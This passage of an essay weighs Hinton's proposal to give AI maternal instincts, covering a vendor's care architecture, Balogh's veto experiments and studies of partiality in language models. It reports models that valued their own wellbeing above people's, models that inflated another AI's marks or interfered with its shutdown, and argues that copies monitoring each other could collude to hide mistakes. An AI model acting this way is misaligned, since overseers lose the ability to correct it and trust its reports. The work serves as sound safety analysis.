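In April 2026 an American company, Zenodelic.ai, announced that it had the technical answer to Hinton's call. *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (Zenodelic.ai, 2026) describes a "Maternal Care Architecture" by the company's researcher Sean Webb, which gives a language model a map of its "self" and attaches human welfare and user safety to it at the highest strength. The company says that these attachments override the system's concern for its own survival and that the design is "ready for live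 testing" on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. These are a vendor's claims, and the announcement includes no test of whether the attachments would hold in that model.

In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to care about people outside the conversation. Claude should give more weight to instructions from Anthropic, its business customers and its users than to those from other people. The constitution thus distinguishes whom Claude should obey from whom it should care about. It describes what Anthropic wants and is not evidence that the models behave that way.

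Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, ran experiments in a very small simulated world. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so a "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves. A few simulated people become thirsty and ask for water, which the child must bring within two steps. The child can bring water, earn a reward by doing its own task, or replace the water, which may be poisoned.

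The child learns to grade each action by the harm it eventually leads to. An action gets 1 if nobody is harmed, 0.2 if a request is missed and 0 if somebody is poisoned. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, replacing the water gets 1 because the child can still serve it in time. Doing its own task first gets 0.2 because, although this harms nobody immediately, it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it. A veto then forbids every action graded below 0.5 if at least one action is graded 0.5 or higher.

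The veto prevents a large reward from outweighing care. Suppose the child instead multiplied the reward for each action by its grade. Bringing clean water, with a reward of 3, would score 3 × 1 = 3. Ignoring the request and doing a task worth 20 instead would score 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the thirsty person would go without. Under the veto, the child brings the water however much the other task is worth.

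In Balogh's own tests, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and produced no harmful speech in 270 episodes of a second simulation. The guarantees hold only if the training rule and the veto also stay protected, and if the network is given a description of who needs help instead of having to infer it from what people say. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother, which is the case Hinton worries about. He also has no general result showing that the child would choose to keep its care if it could remove it.

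Balogh's construction does show what strength without partiality could look like. The grades depend on a person's situation, not their name, so they apply equally to people who arrive after the mother has left. When an action affects several people, the lowest grade counts. But the original description of situations is not enough when two requests compete or the stock is limited, the kind of case in which Aquinas had to decide between a father and a stranger. The design is also closer to LeCun's guardrails than to Hinton's mother, since the network still pursues its own reward while a separate rule restrains it.

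### Which people current models favour

Questionnaires suggest that language models express more impartial views than people do. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models moral statements that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes. Most of the models strongly favoured helping everyone impartially and rejected harming some people for a greater good. People who identify with all humanity tend to have the same two attitudes. However, a model that has learned to give respectable answers would also produce this pattern, and the questionnaire did not test how the models act.

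The models show more partiality when researchers ask less directly. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, had dozens of models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Almost all the base models, and some of those trained further to follow instructions, wrote more positively about "we" and more negatively about "they". Selecting the training text considerably reduced the bias, which supports the idea that designers can change this partiality.

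In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, the opposite of what we would expect if it favoured its maker's country. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

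These rankings may be weaker evidence about the model than they seem. A model that must pick one of two options cannot indicate that two lives are equally valuable, and small tendencies can add up to a clear ranking across many forced choices. All three studies also used models that developers have since replaced. None tested whether a system would sacrifice a stranger's interests for its own user, the kind of partiality a motherly assistant would be most likely to have.

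### Do AI systems favour one another?

The best-known evidence comes from *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS*). Language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between products, scientific papers and films. In each pair, a person had written one description and a language model the other. The models chose the option with the machine-written description more often than human raters did. The human raters provide a baseline, since the machine-written descriptions might simply have been better.

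The finding concerns style and does not show that the models cared what happened to other AI systems. The bias could still hurt people. If employers use such models to sort job applications, a candidate who writes her own letter may lose to one who pays for an AI system to write his. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a similar bias in models that graded summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it preferred that writing.

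*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which a model working on a task learned that another AI system might be shut down. Some models gave the other system better marks than it deserved or interfered with the shutdown, and they did so more for systems they had cooperated with before. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use, and a model may have been acting out a familiar story about loyal machines. The result is still a problem for Hinton, who relies on AI mothers to restrain one another.

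Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists eight principles that superintelligent systems might follow. He has high confidence that they would put their own needs above those of less sentient species. He has low confidence that they would feel any special duty to the humans who made them, because care for parents and offspring may be unique to living things. He says he has no empirical evidence for the list.

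The theory of kin selection gives less support than it might seem to the expectation that AI systems would side with one another against people. Two copies of one model are as alike as two cells of the same body. If half of all AI systems were copies of model A and half were copies of model B, the relatedness between two copies of A would be 1. The chance that two random systems were of the same kind would be 0.5, so the relatedness between an A and a B would be (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. Applied to AI, the formula predicts that rival families of models would harm one another, and it gives no reason to expect all AI systems to unite against people.

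It also predicts nothing about conduct unless natural selection is at work. Companies decide how many copies of an AI model to run, and they prefer the models that customers like, which is more like breeding dogs than natural selection. A tendency to favour other copies at people's expense would spread only if it went unnoticed or helped the product sell. That could change if systems became able to copy themselves.

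Copies might also cooperate without any preference for each other. Suppose two copies of a model inspect each other's work, and each can report the other's mistakes or hide them. Since they run the same program in the same situation, each can expect the other to make the same choice. If both want to avoid correction, both may hide the mistakes. A million copies of one AI mother would therefore be poor guards against a rogue copy, particularly since the fault that turned it against people would probably be present in all of them.
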